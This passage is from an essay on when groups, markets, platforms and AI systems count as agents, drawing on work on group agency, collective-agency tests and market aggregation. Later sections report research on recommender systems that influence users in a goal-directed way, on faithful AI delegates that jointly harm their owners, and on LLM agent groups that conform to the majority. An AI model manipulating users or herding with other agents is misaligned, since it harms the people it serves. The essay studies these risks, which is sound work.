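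*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) argues against judging agency by behaviour alone. The best poker player may lose because of bad cards, while a thermostat may keep a room at the right temperature without considering any alternative. The paper proposes that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rules by which it processes information. A person who learns from losing at poker meets this condition, but a thermostat with a fixed rule does not. The paper doesn't claim that every system that meets the condition is an agent.

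### Why a group needs a procedure

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for agency. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), an agent must have representations of the world, such as beliefs, and motivations, such as desires. It must also be able to process these and act on them. List and Pettit's example is a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. Pettit explains that the robot has to register the details of each situation and adjust its actions to them.

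List and Pettit think that companies, governments, churches and universities can meet these conditions too. But a group doesn't meet them just because its members do. Suppose the brick town has a council of three. The council has agreed to require filters on the kilns if the smoke makes people ill (p) and filters would prevent this (q).

| | p: the smoke makes people ill | q: filters would prevent this | p and q |
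|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Bob | yes | no | no |
| Cath | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each councillor's views are consistent. But if the council takes the majority view on every question, it believes that the smoke makes people ill and that filters would prevent this, yet rejects the claim that both are true. This is the discursive dilemma. The council can't act on its beliefs, because they give it a reason to require filters and a reason not to. Its decision will depend on which question the chair puts to the vote.

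List and Pettit described and generalised the problem in a 2002 paper, which *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012) calls one of the main reference points for a large literature. They proved that no voting procedure can always avoid such contradictions if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, counts all members equally and decides every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

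A group that wants consistent beliefs therefore has to give something up. If the council votes on p and q separately and derives its decision from the results, it will require filters, although two of its three members think the case for them fails. If it votes only on whether to require filters, it will decide against them, but it will have no official view on whether the smoke is harmful, which it might need for its next decision.

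In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group with declared purposes will face inconsistencies among its judgments and will have to make them consistent as a whole. The group may then hold a view that most of its members reject, and he considers such a group an agent in its own right. By contrast, a crowd of neighbours passing buckets of water to put out a fire share an aim for one evening, but they have no agreed way to decide which house to save if a second catches fire.

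Some philosophers doubt that this makes the council a real agent. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, asks whether group agency is a fiction. One reason for doubt is that members can vote strategically. Bob doesn't want to require filters. If the council votes on p and q separately, he can get his way by pretending to think the smoke is harmless, since p will then lose by two votes to one. Someone who looks only at the council's official beliefs will conclude that it has changed its mind about the smoke, even though none of its members has.

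This shows that you sometimes need to look at the members to explain what a group did, but the group's judgments can still help you predict what it will do. If the council has officially accepted that the smoke makes people ill, a kiln owner can expect it to take complaints about smoke seriously, without knowing how each councillor voted or why.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

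List and Pettit's conditions are easiest to check in a group that keeps minutes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that doesn't require minutes, defining agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

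Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it heads for 75% of the time and slips to the opposite one 25% of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, or makes the floor so slippery that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Either change makes left the better choice. If the mouse learns of the change and starts heading left, it passes the test.

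A further experiment separates the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the chance of finding cheese is the same in both squares, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice. So it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

The mouse can learn about these changes by trial and error, so the test doesn't require foresight. It is weaker than a test of whether kiln owners act before a smoke tax arrives. But it is stricter than the definition in *The ground of optimization*, which covers any system that reliably returns to a small set of states. Kenton and colleagues point out that this definition leaves open which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment.

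Whether a system passes the test can depend on whether you include the process that created it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat fails by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Similarly, an AI system that has stopped learning usually fails, while the training process that produced it passes.

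The test's result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the mouse's goal will appear to be reaching a particular square. Kagan and colleagues criticise the related proposal that agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, because it makes agency a fact about a point of view and not about the system. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the frame. But once people agree on the variables, experiments can in principle settle whether the system adapts.

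The test is less reliable for counting agents. Kenton and colleagues consider a robot that helps a person and has exactly the same goal. Their method attributes all the decisions to one agent, which they acknowledge is wrong.

### One actor in place of many

Jørgensen and colleagues address this problem directly. They treat a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, with one goal-directed actor in place of the members, correctly predicts how the group responds when something changes. Their formal condition compares two ways of reaching a prediction:

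summary of (detailed model after a change) = simple model after the matching change

There are two ways to predict what a group will do after a change to its members. You can work out what each member does and then summarise the result, or you can first summarise the group as a single actor and then work out what that actor would do. If both methods give the same answer for every change the single-actor model is meant to cover, you can ignore the individual members without losing anything the summary was meant to keep.

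By this standard, a shared goal isn't enough to make a group an agent. Suppose two porters are carrying a crate and can use either the front door or the back door. Each gets 2 if they both choose the front, 1 if they both choose the back, and nothing if they choose different doors. If each expects the other to choose the back, each does best by choosing it too, so they can get stuck with the worse option. A single person controlling both porters would always choose the front. The porters would become a collective agent if each chose a door on the assumption that the other would make the same choice.

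Trivial goals are another difficulty. You can describe a rock as an agent that is equally happy with every outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything can be described this way, so the description never yields a false prediction but never yields a useful one either. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would behave differently in at least two sets of circumstances, which rules out the rock.

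Their actor-critic example shows how a goal can belong to a system but to none of its parts. In an actor-critic program, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose the program chooses between two posts and is rewarded for replies. Post A gets a reply from 20% of readers and post B from 50%. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to follow the critic's predictions, but together they choose B. If readers changed so that 60% of them replied to A, the critic would revise its prediction and the actor would switch to A.

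Christiano noticed that a reasonable-looking diagram of such a program, with the critic as the only agent, wrongly implies that the program isn't trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested, without proving it, that one could also treat the whole program as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that in a one-step version, a model with a single reward-maximising actor makes the same predictions as the detailed model.

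Proposition 16 in their paper also gives a way to rule out collective agency. It shows that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if every member follows a fixed rule and would keep to it whatever changed elsewhere, provided two conditions hold. First, every situation in the simple model must match some change one could make in the detailed model. Second, the simple model must not lump different situations together when it summarises the information on which the group acts.

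The second condition matters because a model can leave out the information that explains a group's decisions. For example, the clerks in a licensing office might always approve small kilns and reject large ones. A model that includes only the number of applications, and not the kiln sizes, will make the office look stricter whenever more people apply for large kilns, even though the clerks' rule hasn't changed.

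Selection can create the same impression. In the earlier example, a smoke tax made the brick industry cleaner by changing which kilns grew faster, although no kiln changed its methods. A model that includes the output of each kind of kiln explains the change with fixed rules, but without that detail the industry can look as if it adapted to the tax. So before calling an industry an agent, it is worth checking whether the apparent adaptation disappears in a more detailed model.

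### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues tried out their definition in a computer simulation of 1,000 citizens divided among five countries. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's well-being is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

where q is the pollution from the citizen's own country and Q is the total from all five. The citizen gains from some local pollution, because it comes with useful production, but the gains shrink as it increases, and everyone suffers from the total. The numbers a, b and d differ from person to person. The researchers then reduced a for many citizens by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign against pollution might.

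Their simple model replaces each country's citizens with one actor whose well-being follows the same kind of formula. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to predict how this actor's preferences should change when the citizens' preferences do. They then tested the predictions on 500 new examples and compared them with a forecast that pollution would stay where it was before anyone's preferences changed.

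| How the country votes | Error when forecasting no change | Error when each country is one actor | Effect of treating countries as actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | error falls by 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | error falls by 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | error rises by 9.3% |

In VCG (Vickrey–Clarke–Groves) voting, citizens report their preferences and the country chooses the level of pollution that gives them the greatest total well-being. A system of payments makes it in each citizen's interest to report honestly. The sum of the citizens' formulas is another formula of the same kind, so the single-actor model is guaranteed to fit these countries. The 95.0% is therefore mostly a check that the neural network learned the task. The result for median voting, where the country adopts the middle preference, is more informative because the model was not guaranteed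 to fit.

Under the random dictator rule, the country picks a citizen by lot and does what that citizen wants. Treating the country as one actor under this rule made the predictions 9.3% worse than forecasting no change. Each possible dictator is an agent, but the country's goal depends on who is drawn. If the country permanently kept the first dictator it drew, the single-actor model would fit exactly, because the country's preferences would be the dictator's. A group can therefore be a collective agent even if it ignores almost all of its members.

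The researchers call the simulation a proof of concept and say they put simplicity ahead of realism. Its citizens always choose their best response, which real voters don't. In the simulation, treating a country as an agent predicted pollution much better than assuming nothing would change, but that baseline is easy to beat. A neural network that predicted pollution directly, without treating the country as an agent, might do just as well. The researchers didn't report such a test, so the simulation doesn't show that agency is the best explanation.

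### Testing the market, the crowd and the platform

None of these researchers tested a real market, crowd or social media platform. The verdicts below are reasoning from their definitions, not findings.

The brick market has nothing like the council's official beliefs, so it fails List and Pettit's conditions. It does better on the test of Jørgensen and colleagues. The market behaves like an imaginary person who owns all the kilns, values bricks exactly as the builders do and ignores the smoke. Both would make 60 lots at a cost of £40 a lot and 50 lots at £50, and neither would change its output if the smoke became twice as harmful. Economists have worked out when such an imaginary person can stand in for a whole market.

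A change in ownership would be a harder test. Suppose one company buys all the kilns, while the cost of bricks and the builders' wishes stay the same. The imaginary person would still make 60 lots, but a profit-maximising company would raise the price to about £70 and sell about 30. The market seemed to have a stable goal only because the kilns were competing. Jørgensen and colleagues let the modeller decide which changes the simple model has to handle, so one can call the market an agent with respect to changes in cost but not changes in ownership. Anyone planning market reforms should test the model on those reforms.

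Residents who are deciding whether the smoke is dangerous have no procedure for making their opinions consistent. If each person always gives the same weight to the same neighbours' opinions, and the model keeps track of who believes what, Proposition 16 rules out calling the crowd a non-trivial agent. An experimenter could test whether the crowd adapts to the effects of its opinion by announcing that the council will close the kilns if most residents think the smoke is dangerous. If opinions don't change, the crowd isn't adapting. If they do, the experimenter should check whether kiln workers have simply become more reluctant to admit that the smoke is harmful, because that would make the workers agents, but not the crowd. Residents who formed an association with a constitution and regular votes could meet List and Pettit's conditions.

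A ranking algorithm is the easiest case. One could change which posts prompt replies, perhaps with simulated users, and see which posts the algorithm then promotes. A copy that has stopped learning will rank posts as before. If the company retrains the algorithm on the new behaviour and it starts promoting different posts, the algorithm and its training together pass the test of Kenton and colleagues, with the engagement score as the goal. Whether they would satisfy Kagan and colleagues is less clear, because Kagan and colleagues want the system's own activity to change its rules, and engineers may decide when to retrain the algorithm.

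Finding out whether the algorithm is trying to change its users requires another experiment. Some researchers proposed making recommendation systems safer by rewarding them for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues replied that if the model learns from past behaviour, a change in how people react to recommendations will still alter its predictions, and then the recommendations. The system may therefore still influence people in a goal-directed way.

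A simulation can test whether an algorithm has a longer-term aim. In it, users who see angry posts this week react no differently this week but reply more to everything next week. An algorithm that has learned to maximise replies over several months should show more angry posts, while one that has learned to maximise only immediate replies should not.

The whole platform, with its users, creators and advertisers, is the hardest case. The company that runs it probably qualifies as a group agent because it has managers and procedures. But creators want followers, advertisers want sales and users want many different things, and these groups have no common procedure for settling their differences.

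One could test whether the platform as a whole is an agent by paying creators for keeping followers for a year, leaving the company's income and ranking formula unchanged, and comparing how well two models predict the result. One model would treat the platform as a single actor trying to capture attention, and the other would give the company, creators, advertisers and users separate goals. If the single-actor model predicted the effects of this and other changes as well as the second model did, there would be a good case for calling the platform an agent. The second model seems more likely to predict better, because creators would have a new reason to change their posts while the company would have no new reason to change its ranking.

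### What depends on the answer

If a company is an agent that aims to keep people on its site longer, and a regulator stops it from promoting posts that attract replies, it will probably look for another way to keep them there. A ranking algorithm that has stopped learning won't do this, though the company may retrain it. A market that isn't an agent won't plan a response either, but its members may each find a way around a new rule, and the combined effect can look planned.

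Something can count as one agent for prediction without being the right thing to hold responsible. When the council votes on p and q separately and requires filters, a kiln owner who objects can't blame a majority of its members, because two of the three thought the case for filters failed. It makes sense to hold the council itself responsible, since it has a procedure for hearing the objection and reconsidering. The actor-critic program also counts as one agent for prediction, but if it promotes harmful posts, people should complain to its developers. Kagan and colleagues warn that mistaking agent-like behaviour for agency can lead people to assign responsibility to the wrong thing.

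Whether a group counts as an agent also affects which remedies are worth trying. You can give the council new evidence, and you can change an actor-critic program's goal by changing its reward. The brick market has no decision-maker to persuade, so a remedy has to change what its members do, as a tax does. On a platform, a regulator may need both approaches, giving the company a reason to change its ranking formula and creators a reason to change what they post.

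## Whether a market behaves as if it had a goal

As long as the kilns compete, the brick market produces as many lots as a single imaginary owner would if that owner valued bricks exactly as the builders do and ignored the smoke. Economists have studied when one such person can represent a whole market and what that person would have to want. Some of their results make a market look as if it had a goal, but the goal tends to change when wealth moves between people.

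### What competition achieves

In a competitive equilibrium, people buy what they like best among the things they can afford, firms maximize profit at the going prices, and supply matches demand. The first welfare theorem states that such an equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no rearrangement of production and goods could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

To prove this, suppose some rearrangement would be better for Sue and no worse for anyone else. Sue couldn't have afforded her new goods, or she would already have bought them. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their old ones, or they could have bought the new ones and had money left for something extra. So the new goods cost more in total than people had to spend. But people's spending money is the value of everything they own plus the firms' profits, and the firms are already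 making the largest profits possible at those prices. The economy therefore can't supply the new goods.

*The Market's Social Welfare Function* (DeLong, 2003) lists the main conditions for a market to be efficient. There must be no externalities, no increasing returns to scale, and no buyers or sellers powerful enough to set prices. Buyers must know what they are buying, and there must be a market for everything people care about, including insurance against future risks. The brick market is inefficient because its smoke is an externality.

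Where the conditions hold, a market is aligned in the broad sense with the people who trade in it, but only by the weak standard of Pareto efficiency. If one landowner owns everything in town and the other families own nothing, that is Pareto efficient, because any help for the families would leave the landowner worse off. Efficiency doesn't determine whose wishes count most, since by the second welfare theorem, under stronger assumptions, a market can reach any efficient outcome if someone first redistributes what people own.

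### One pound, one vote

In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, the economist Takashi Negishi (1960) showed that a competitive equilibrium also maximises a particular sum:

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Here U is each person's utility, a number for how well off they are in their own judgment, and α is the weight on that utility, equal to 1 divided by the utility that person would gain from an extra pound of income. Negishi assumed that having more of something never makes an extra unit of it worth more to a person, and that production has no increasing returns.

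DeLong derives the weights as follows. If the weighted sum of everyone's wellbeing is as large as possible, moving a little bread from one person to another can't increase it, so the weight times the value of extra bread must be the same for both. And people buy bread until another £1 of it is worth as much to them as £1 spent on anything else. So someone who values an extra £1 half as much must have twice the weight.

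Extra money usually matters less to rich people, so they get more weight. Suppose the landowner has £900, a poor family has £100, and each one's utility is the logarithm of their money. An extra pound is then worth nine times as much to the family, and the landowner's weight is nine times the family's. If you divide £1,000 between them to maximise

0.9 × log(landowner's money) + 0.1 × log(family's money)

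you get £900 and £100, which is what they started with. With equal weights you would get £500 each. If the family then wins £300 from the landowner in court, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4, and the sum has its maximum at the new division.

The weights come from the result they are supposed to explain, which makes the market's apparent goal much less impressive. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, describe them as "one dollar, one vote". They also point out that the result holds in an economy with only one good, where nobody has any reason to trade. Whatever people own there still maximises some weighted sum. They conclude that markets accept inequality rather than create it.

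The apparent goal is more stable in a special case discussed by Garg, Tao and Végh (2024). Suppose that doubling everything a person has always doubles that person's utility. The equilibrium then maximises a weighted geometric mean of utilities, in which the weights are the traders' budgets. For the landowner and the family this is

(landowner's utility)⁰·⁹ × (family's utility)⁰·¹

As long as each of them keeps the same share of total income, the formula stays the same even if a flood destroys half the bricks. So one can predict what this market will do after a flood by working out what would maximise a fixed goal, but this method doesn't work after the court case because the case changes the shares.

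Negishi's weights are also used in advice to governments. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, explains that some climate models add up the welfare of different regions and assume that a dollar matters more to poor people. Without further adjustment, the policy that maximizes total welfare in these models is to move income to poor regions until all regions are equally rich. Modellers who wanted advice only about climate prevented this by giving rich regions more weight, so that a dollar counts the same everywhere. Stanton says most users of the models don't know about this adjustment.

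She describes the resulting advice as optimal only in a world where nobody can redistribute income. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* replies that it isn't optimal even then, because a good government would still count everyone's utility equally. Suppose a measure costs someone with an income of $50,000 a year $10 and saves someone with an income of $1,000 a year $9. Under Negishi's weights, this is a net loss of $1. If everyone's utility counts equally and is the logarithm of income, the benefit is about 45 times the cost. It is therefore risky to treat what a market seems to maximise as what people ought to want.

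### When one person can't stand in for many

Economists often simplify a model by replacing all its consumers with one "representative agent" whose choices match their combined choices. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this is unjustified, because a group of perfectly rational people need not behave like one rational person.

Suppose Ravi and Sue each have £12 to spend on fruit. Ravi buys six apples first and spends the rest on pears. Sue buys six pears first and spends the rest on apples.

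| | Apples £1, pears £2 | Apples £2, pears £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ravi | 6 apples, 3 pears | 6 apples |
| Sue | 6 pears | 3 apples, 6 pears |
| Together | 6 apples, 9 pears | 9 apples, 6 pears |

When apples cost £1 and pears £2, Ravi and Sue together spent £24 on 6 apples and 9 pears, though 9 apples and 6 pears would have cost £21. When the prices were swapped, they spent £24 on 9 apples and 6 pears, though 6 apples and 9 pears would have cost £21. A consistent shopper wouldn't choose each basket over the other when the other was cheaper. Ravi and Sue also bought more pears when pears cost more, because apples were then cheap and Ravi had money left over. Both of them know what they want, but no single set of preferences explains their combined shopping.

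In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that most of the regular features of a rational person's excess demand can disappear when many people's are added together. Excess demand is how much people want of each good at given prices, minus how much they already have. Only three features always survive. Small price changes don't cause sudden jumps, the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell, and doubling every price changes nothing. Debreu proved that any pattern of total excess demand with these three features could come from some group of ordinary consumers, at least while no price is too close to zero.

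So a market may have several equilibria, and may move away from some of them after a small disturbance. People with the same tastes and possessions could end up with different prices, depending on where trading began. Kirman and a colleague proved that total demand can be just as odd even when everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income.

This is compatible with Negishi's result that every equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, because his weights are fitted to one equilibrium at a time. When prices change, people's incomes can change, and the weights with them, whereas a rational person would keep the same goal.

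Even when a representative agent exists, it can be a bad guide to what people want. Kirman describes an example by the economist Michael Jerison in which the representative's choices exactly match the combined choices of two people. The representative prefers situation A to situation B, but both people prefer B to A, so a government that chose A to please the representative would make both of them worse off.

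A new policy can also change who the representative is. Kirman cites a model of the stock market in which regulators limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. The limit affects only some investors, so the imaginary investor who matched the market before the rule no longer does. The brick market's imaginary owner also stops matching the market once one company buys all the kilns.

These results show only what can happen. Kirman reports that differences between people can make total demand better behaved. If shoppers switch from apples to pears at different prices, total demand changes gradually even though each person switches suddenly. In an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont, sufficiently varied preferences lead to one stable equilibrium, even if consumers choose badly, as long as they stay within their budgets.

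Even a well-behaved total may not look like the choices of a sensible person. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) modeled an economy of varied households that can't fully insure themselves or freely choose their working hours. To produce the same totals, a single household would need preferences that were unstable or had a shape economists normally rule out. According to the paper, attempts to fit one household to American data often run into the same problem. Jackson and Yariv's *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* likewise finds that a representative whose preferences have the same structure as the population's exists only under very restrictive conditions.

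### A group in which everyone has a veto

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a market can resist being exploited through a series of trades without having a utility function. He was questioning a common argument about rational agents, which holds that a system either acts as if it were maximising a single utility function or can be exploited. For example, someone who has X and would pay a pound to swap it for Y, another to swap Y for Z and a third to swap Z for X would end up with X again and be £3 poorer.

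He compared it to a committee that changes something only if every member agrees. Suppose Ravi and Sue share a market stall and must both agree to any change in what it sells. They value three possible stocks of goods as follows.

| | Ravi | Sue |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 |
| Y | 7 | 4 |
| Z | 6 | 6 |

If the stall has X, Ravi and Sue will both agree to switch to Z. If it has Y, Ravi vetoes Z because it would take him from 7 to 6. If it has Z, Sue vetoes Y because it would take her from 6 to 4. They won't switch between X and Y in either direction. So a stall that starts with X can end up with Z, but one that starts with Y keeps Y.

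Nobody can exploit Ravi and Sue through a cycle of trades, because they never agree to a change that leaves either of them worse off. But you can't explain their choices by giving each stock a single score. They refuse to switch between X and Y in either direction, and likewise between Y and Z. If that meant the stocks in each pair had equal scores, X and Z would have equal scores too, yet they always switch from X to Z.

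Wentworth said that the distribution of wealth in a real market is a hidden variable that makes the result depend on the path taken to reach it. Two markets with identical prices can respond differently to the same offer because different people own the goods. The traders also won't spontaneously vote to redistribute their wealth, since those who stood to lose would refuse.

Nate Soares, another AI researcher, illustrates this in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms, and a mushroom costs three peppers. (Soares's figures contain a calculus error, so these are recalculated from his formulas.) If Alice owns nearly everything, she might have 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and she will accept an outsider's offer of 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Bob owns nearly everything, he might have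 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and he will turn down the same offer. The price of a mushroom is the same in both cases, so someone who sees only prices can't predict the answer.

### Could the traders agree on a goal?

Soares doubted that smart traders would put up with their vetoes. If an offer would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, Alice would veto it. If the next offer would take two mushrooms from Bob and give Alice three peppers, Bob would veto that one. But if they accepted both, Alice would have two extra peppers and could give one to Bob. Soares expected capable traders to find some arrangement like this, because otherwise they would miss out on the extra peppers.

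He persuaded Wentworth, who explained the revised view in *Why Not Subagents* (2023). Traders can sign a contract to give up some vetoes, using chance to keep the terms fair. Suppose Ravi and Sue's stall has a 20% chance of having X and being offered Y, and an 80% chance of having Y and being offered Z.

| | Ravi's average | Sue's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 6.2 | 5.6 |
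| Sue gives up hers, Ravi has a 1 in 4 chance of giving up his | 6.8 | 4.4 |

Ravi would refuse to give up his veto completely, but both gain from the lottery contract. They still end up with Y 80% of the time, but the other 20% of the time they now get Z instead of X. Wentworth argues that a group will have reasons to sign such contracts until it acts like a single utility maximiser. He adds that if economists are right that real markets have no representative agent, somebody should be able to get rich by arranging the missing contracts.

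I think the contracts would be harder to arrange than this implies. Ravi and Sue have to agree on the odds of each offer, and Wentworth acknowledges that the argument may fail when people's beliefs differ. If Ravi loses the lottery and has to swap a 7 for a 6, someone must enforce the swap. In a market with millions of traders, the cost of finding them, persuading them and enforcing the terms could easily exceed the gains. So the absence of such contracts doesn't show that markets already have a single goal.

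Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, suggested instead in the comments that an agent can avoid bad results without settling all its preferences if it plans ahead. If Ravi and Sue have X and know that they can switch to Y and then to Z, they can treat the two steps as one plan and end up with Z, which both prefer to X, without deciding whether Y is better than Z. Wentworth objected that real traders rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that they can plan with probabilities, and that an opportunity they never notice gives them no reason to change their preferences.

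Thornley's suggestion suits a single mind better than a market. Once the stall has Y, Ravi has 7 and would rather keep Y, so Sue will agree to the plan only if she trusts him to take the second step. In the dialogue, Soares accepts that many real systems pass up certain gains, and Wentworth points out that even the best financial markets consist of poorly coordinated people. They still disagree about how much we can learn about very capable AI from such markets.

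### Traders who bid at random

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) tested whether a market can do well by its members without anyone in it being clever. They replaced human traders with programs that submitted random bids and offers. The programs didn't learn, remember or try to make a profit. The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer.

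The one restriction on some of the programs was that buyers couldn't bid more than the goods were worth to them and sellers couldn't accept less than their costs. That was enough to bring efficiency close to 100%, meaning that the traders together made nearly all the gains possible from trade. Gode and Sunder concluded that a market can produce "aggregate rationality" even from irrational individuals.

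A small example shows why the restriction matters. A kiln owner has one lot of bricks, which cost £40 to make. One builder values the lot at £100 and another values it at £50, so the largest possible gain from a sale is £60. In each round, the kiln owner asks for a random price between £40 and £100, and a builder picked at random bids a random amount up to what the lot is worth to them. This continues until a bid meets the asking price. The builder who values the lot at £100 succeeds in 30% of attempts and the other in under 2%, so the bricks go to the builder who values them more about 95% of the time. The average gain is 96% of the maximum. If both builders could bid up to £100, each would be equally likely to win, and the average gain would be only 58% of the maximum.

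The restriction therefore explains much of what we might have credited to the traders' intelligence. Gode and Sunder treated it as market discipline, but a builder with £500 in the bank could bid £90 for bricks worth £50 to her. She doesn't because she would lose £40. The programs have no goals, but the restriction builds in a sensible trader's aim of avoiding losses.

Efficiency is also a poor guide to prices. In the example, the bricks could sell to the first builder for £45 or £95, and the total gain would be £60 either way. A market can therefore score well on efficiency while one side gets nearly all the benefit. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeated the simulation and found that the results depended crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules.

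Models with random traders explain some results that the standard theory gets wrong. According to that theory, if bricks sell for £60, a law against charging more than £80 should make no difference, but similar price limits do affect the results of laboratory markets with human traders. In *Double Auction Dynamics*, Gode and Sunder (2003) found that a model with random traders accounts for many of these effects, though not all. A limit can matter in such a model because it rules out some of the bids and offers that the traders would otherwise have made.

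The 1993 experiment shows why a market's good results are not enough to infer that it has a goal. The market consisted only of random numbers, a rule against losses and an auction, yet it repeatedly achieved nearly all the possible gains. An observer who saw only those gains might conclude that something was trying to achieve them.

### When it makes sense to say what a market wants

Telling a kiln owner that "the market wants garden walls" can be useful. The phrase means that people with money are buying bricks for garden walls, and that a kiln making suitable bricks will probably sell them. The prediction should hold even if clay gets more expensive or a kiln burns down, as long as roughly the same people have the money.

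The claim that the market wants garden walls may fail if the landowner who buys them dies and leaves the estate to twenty poor families. The families mend their chimneys, so the kilns start making chimney bricks. It would be misleading to say that the market had changed its mind, since everyone still alive wants what they wanted before. The claim is also misleading when used to justify a decision. A councillor who says that the town should have more garden walls because the market wants them is saying that the landowner wants them, and hasn't asked the families with broken chimneys or the people who breathe the kiln smoke.

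The same caution applies to a social media platform, where people have influence through what they do as well as what they spend. If a tenth of readers write most of the replies, and that tenth likes arguments, creators who want replies will write arguments. Someone looking at the feed may think that users in general want them, even if the other nine-tenths would rather read something else.

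## Whether aligned members make an aligned group

An AI system can serve its owner perfectly and still help make them worse off. Suppose ten farmers pump water from the same underground source, and each has an AI delegate that faithfully looks after that farmer's interests. Running an extra pump earns a farmer £3 a day but lowers the water level, which costs each of the ten farmers £1 a day.

Each delegate works out that running the extra pump will make its farmer £2 a day better off, whatever the other nine do. So all ten extra pumps run, and each farmer gains £3 a day but loses £10, leaving them £7 a day worse off than if none had run.

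Each delegate understood and obeyed its farmer. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, each is directly aligned but not socially aligned. A delegate that worked for all ten farmers would compare a gain of £3 with a cost of £10 and leave the pump off.

Christiano and Kosoy hoped that faithful delegates would bargain their way out of such traps, but the bargain must meet demanding conditions. Breaking it gains a farmer £2 a day, so the penalty must be more than £2, or more than £4 if inspectors catch only half of the cheats. Farmers must also be willing to join. If four delegates agree to keep their pumps off while the other six keep pumping, each of the four farmers loses £6 instead of £7, so the agreement benefits them. But the six outsiders lose only £3 each. A fifth farmer who joined would lose £5 instead of £3, so the agreement stops growing at four.

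A contract that takes effect only if all ten sign does better. Refusing to sign leaves a farmer at minus £7 and signing brings the farmer back to zero, so every delegate should sign. This works only if the delegates believe the condition will be enforced. A delegate that expects the other nine to keep their pumps off anyway will refuse to sign, because its farmer would then gain £2 a day.

### A hundred and one voters

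Groups can also do much better than their members. Suppose 101 residents of the brick town vote on whether the smoke is dangerous. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that the majority is right is the chance that at least 51 of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. The majority has about a 98% chance of being right. It is wrong only if at least 51 voters are wrong, and on average about 40 are. With three voters the chance is 65%, and with eleven it is 75%. The Marquis de Condorcet published this argument in 1785. By the same argument, if each voter had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 2% of the time.

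Now suppose the residents vote one at a time and in public, and that anyone who sees one side two votes ahead joins that side. If the first two voters agree, everyone after them copies them. If they disagree, the count is level and the next two voters are in the same position. The group ends up right when the first pair to agree is right, which has a probability of

0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.69

On average, fewer than four people express an opinion of their own before the copying starts. The 101 voters are therefore about as reliable as five independent ones, though the final count may look like overwhelming agreement. The result also depends on who votes first. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites an experiment in which changing the order of interacting AI agents substantially altered their collective decisions, although the models and instructions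 stayed the same.

AI voters may not be independent even if they never see each other's votes. If all 101 voters are copies of one model and always give the same answer, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single copy.

### Following the majority

Researchers can measure how much AI agents conform. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) typically used groups of 50 agents, all running on the same language model. Each agent supported one of two opinions, such as "pro-immigration" or "anti-immigration", or "cats" or "dogs". At each step, a randomly chosen agent saw a list of what all the others supported and chose which opinion to support. The agents had no memory and gave no reasons for their choices. The researchers tested nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

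They describe the state of a group by a number m, which is 1 if everyone supports opinion A, −1 if everyone supports B and 0 if the group is evenly split. For almost all the models and opinions, one formula gave a good estimate of the chance that an agent would choose A:

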